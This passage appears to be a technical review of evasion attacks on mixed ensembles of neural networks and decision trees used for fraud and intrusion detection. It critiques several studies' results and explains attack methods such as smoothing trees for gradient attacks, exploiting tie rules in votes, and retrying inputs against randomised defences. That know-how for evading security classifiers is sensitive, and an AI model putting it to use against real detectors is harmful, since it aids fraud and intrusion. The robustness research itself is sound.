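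|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.00 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | 2.09 | 8.57 | 5.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.96 | 0.99 |

A narrow switch approximates the trees closely but has almost no slope, while a wide one has usable slopes but gives a very different score. At every width in the table, the slopes correctly indicate that the attacker should lower both features. But at a width of 0.05, the smoothed score at (0.42, 0.42) is still 0.54, even though the real trees score −1 there and the input evades, so the attacker should check each candidate against the real trees.

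Because a deep tree has many paths, Castiglione and colleagues sample one path per tree to speed up the search. They also add noise to one feature at a time to help the search leave flat regions. They evaluated this only on tree ensembles, but a tester could average the smoothed trees with the other members and run PGD on the combined model.

A third approach is to optimise one change against all the members. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this by summing the members' losses in a Carlini–Wagner attack. One target was an ensemble of networks for handwritten digits, in which a generalist recognised every digit and specialists recognised subsets that attacks tend to confuse. For every image, the attack made all the relevant networks agree on a chosen wrong digit. The changes averaged 2.50 in L2, 81% larger than for a single network. Some of the increase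 may come from the stricter goal, since the attacks on the single network appear to have accepted any wrong digit.

They also combined three detectors of altered images that were not designed to work together. Evading all three required a change 60% larger than the one needed to fool the undefended network. They concluded that combining weak defences doesn't produce a strong one, because the changes remained too small to notice. An increase of 60% or 81% still makes the attack harder, and on tabular data the required change could exceed the attacker's budget.

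Adding up the members' losses can waste effort on members that are already fooled. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) adjusts the weight on each model's loss to reflect how hard that model is to fool. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) treats the problem as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses a change to the input. Both aim to fool every model, which is more than a majority vote requires. With three members, the attacker can attack each of the three pairs and keep the smallest change that works.

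### Attacks aimed at single members

Attacking only the network is a weak test of the whole ensemble. In a majority vote of three models, an attack could make the network misclassify every input without changing any of the ensemble's outputs, if the other two models were still right. The test would show only that the attack did not transfer to those models. He, Wei and colleagues call an attacker who ignores the defence "static" and one who accounts for it "adaptive".

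Zaman and Shahzad tested their six-model intrusion detector against static attackers. They attacked the neural network with FGSM, using a budget of 0.1, and the random forest with ZOO, but never targeted XGBoost, LightGBM or the combined output. They then passed the altered records through the complete system. ZOO is also a weak test of trees, as Rajhans and Khawarey found when they compared it with Square Attack.

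The system has two layers before the vote. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest, labels outliers as malicious. A median filter then replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours. Unlike neighbouring pixels, neighbouring features here have no special relation, because they are components from a mathematical compression of the traffic data. The filter can therefore badly distort an unaltered record. Even on digit images, He, Wei and colleagues found that a median filter didn't increase the change an adaptive attacker needed.

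Zaman and Shahzad report that, on one dataset, accuracy under attack was 72.0% for the undefended network and 84.5% for the complete system. They describe this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is a gain of 12.5 points, or a relative gain of 17.4%. Two undefended models, the support vector machine and the logistic regression, did better than the complete system.

Their precision and F1 figures reveal a more serious problem. All seven rows of results fit a test set of 200 records, with 173 in one class and 27 in the other, and the number that each system got right follows from that:

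| System | Accuracy | Right, larger class (of 173) | Right, smaller class (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Random forest with median filter | 82.0% | 162 | 2 |
| Six-way vote | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| Complete system | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 172 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |

Accuracy rises down the table as the systems give more records the same label. The complete system got every record in the smaller class wrong, so it either missed every attack or raised a false alarm on every harmless record, depending on which class that was. Labelling all 200 records the same way would have scored 86.5%. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that the mixed vote resists even these weak attacks.

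Zaman and Shahzad also overlook ties when they claim that an attacker must fool at least four of the six models. Fooling three produces a tie, which their voting formula doesn't settle. If the software resolves ties as "benign", an attacker needs to fool only the three smooth models (the network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine).

### Attacks on a combined fraud score

*FraudBench*, from August 2026, is a better test because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on the combined output as well as on individual members. They compared a network with two hidden layers, an XGBoost model, and a soft vote of both with a logistic regression. They drew a tenth of the records from each of four datasets and kept a fifth of those for testing:

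| Data | Records before sampling | Features after encoding | Fraud or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% |
| Online payments | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% |
| Loans | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% |
| Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% |

Zeng and colleagues used four protocols, all with an L∞ budget of 0.1 after preprocessing:

- **A:** the attacker may submit any record within the budget.
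- **B:** the tester runs the same attack and then removes invalid records.
- **C1:** the attack repairs each record at every step, for example by recalculating a loan's monthly instalment.
- **C2:** the attack also leaves alone the features that an attacker couldn't control.

Accuracy means little when frauds are this rare, so the main measure is PR-AUC. It summarises the trade-off between catching frauds and raising false alarms across all cutoffs. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of frauds in the data, for example 0.035 for online payments.

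These are the PR-AUC values under Square Attack, with the results of HopSkipJump on XGBoost where the researchers ran it:

| Data | Protocol | Network | XGBoost | Soft vote | HopSkipJump, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | A and B | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.002 |
| Online payments | A | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Online payments | B | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 | not run |
| Loans | A | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.185 |
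| Loans | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 | not run |
| Simulated card payments | A | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | not run |
| Simulated card payments | B | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 | not run |

Under protocol A, the vote scored between the network and XGBoost on all four datasets, so mixing helped only a defender who would otherwise have picked the worse of the two. The differences on the card payments dataset are unreliable, because its test set held only about ten frauds and the results varied by more than 0.2 between random seeds.

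On the loan data, the attack changed the vote's prediction for 2,836 records, compared with 2,797 for the network and 290 for XGBoost. These counts are consistent with a soft vote in which the two smooth models outweigh the trees, although XGBoost may also have flagged fewer loans before the attack.

HopSkipJump's result on the card payments gives reason to doubt XGBoost's apparent lead there. Either Square Attack missed many evading inputs, or HopSkipJump made larger changes than the budget allowed. Zeng and colleagues don't report the size of HopSkipJump's changes. They ran it on only one or two seeds for two of the datasets and didn't use it for their rankings.

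Scores under protocol B provide little information about robustness. When the researchers ran CAPGD on the network, none of the altered online payment records were valid, so filtering should have left nothing to score. Yet the reported PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as the network's score without an attack. The software evidently restored the original records. Under protocol B, Square Attack also left the network's scores within 0.003 of its unattacked scores on the three datasets with validity rules. The reversal between XGBoost and the network on online payments, mentioned earlier, may therefore mostly reflect which model performs better without an attack.

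Attacks that obey the rules from the start are more informative. On the loans, unrestricted CAPGD produced an average of only 3.7 valid records that changed the network's prediction, compared with 2,071 under C1 and 2,832 under C2. On the online payments, C1 produced 94 such records and C2 only 4, because the attacker could no longer control the features that mattered. Even C1 was stricter than a real attacker's limits in one respect, because a change of 0.1 can't turn one category into another when the repair step always restores the original.

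Zeng and colleagues also report PR-AUC under C2 for the vote and for a network trained on attacked records. The card payments have no validity rules, so the first row uses protocol A:

| Data | Network | Network trained on attacks | Soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.093 |

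The vote did far worse than the retrained network on the three datasets with rules. On the loans, its score was about the lowest possible, which happens when every default ranks below every repaid loan.

The figure for online payments is strange. The C2 attack barely affected the network, yet it made the vote perform worse than a random ranking. It also hurt the vote more than the unrestricted Square Attack did (0.030 compared with 0.063), although both attacks could make any valid change within the budget. If the figure is right, Square Attack missed many ways to evade the vote.

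One explanation is that the logistic regression decided the soft vote, since a single extreme probability can determine the result. Another is that the attack was run incorrectly. CAPGD needs gradients, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers applied it to a vote that includes XGBoost. Attacking the logistic regression alone under C2 would help distinguish between these explanations, because it is the only member of the ensemble without separate results.

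### Random selection of members

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues also attacked the combined output, in June 2026, using only its labels. Their defence has ten classifiers, picks about three at random for each query and adds up their probabilities. The random selection contributed little, and the attack's success rates against versions with one part removed show what did more:

| Version | Attack success rate |
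|---|---|
| Complete defence | 32.5% |
| No random selection | 35.6% |
| No added noise in training | 36.8% |
| No feature selection | 51.5% |

The choice of features mattered most, but it may also give the classifiers a shared weakness, because each one receives the top features from one of three rankings. With ten features and ten classifiers, the sets range from one feature to all ten, so the highest-ranked features appear in many of them. An attacker who changes those features affects many classifiers.

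A random defence also lets an attacker retry the same input. If an altered input gets past 30% of the possible selections, an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Even so, evading the complete defence took more queries than evading the original support vector machine on 78% of inputs. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an earlier defence of this kind, which randomised the returned label and reduced the paper's measure of effective attacks by an average of 22.9%.

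Attacks that don't account for the random choice of member can badly understate the loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain why following the average gradient fails. Suppose an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.10 can fool one member by lowering x1 by 0.10, and another by lowering x2 by 0.10. An attacker who follows the average gradient lowers both equally, but the budget allows only 0.071 each, which fools neither member. Lowering x1 alone would succeed whenever the system picked the first member.

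Their attack, ARC, adjusts the input against one member at a time and keeps each adjustment that doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. On small photographs, randomised pairs of networks looked much more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the average-gradient attack, but were less robust than it under ARC. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues didn't run a comparable attack on their defence, which didn't mix networks with trees.

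Dbouk and Shanbhag note that adaptive attacks also broke several early ensembles trained to be diverse, including one that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines.

### When mixing raises the attacker's cost

Mixing makes evasion harder when the small changes that fool one member don't affect the others, because the attacker then needs a larger change or a longer search to change the vote. For a majority vote of three, a tester can measure this on each input by finding the smallest change that fools each member alone, then comparing the second-smallest of those three with the smallest change that fools the vote. If the two are nearly equal, the members share a weakness and the vote adds little protection. The comparison requires strong attacks, since a weak attack on the vote overstates the gap.

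The vote should also beat its best member, because the operator could deploy that member alone. *FraudBench*'s vote didn't under protocol A. Equal weights may be part of the reason, since they let two weak members outweigh a strong one. A majority vote would at least stop a single extreme probability from deciding the result.

A mixed ensemble tested only against attacks on its neural network may still stop an outsider who builds attacks on a similar network and gets one attempt, though this isn't certain, because changes built on a network often fool tree ensembles too. An attacker who can query the system can target the combined vote directly, without relying on transfer. An easy first test of Zaman and Shahzad's detector would be to run Square Attack on the complete system, using the average of the six models' probabilities as the score, and to report the results for each class separately.
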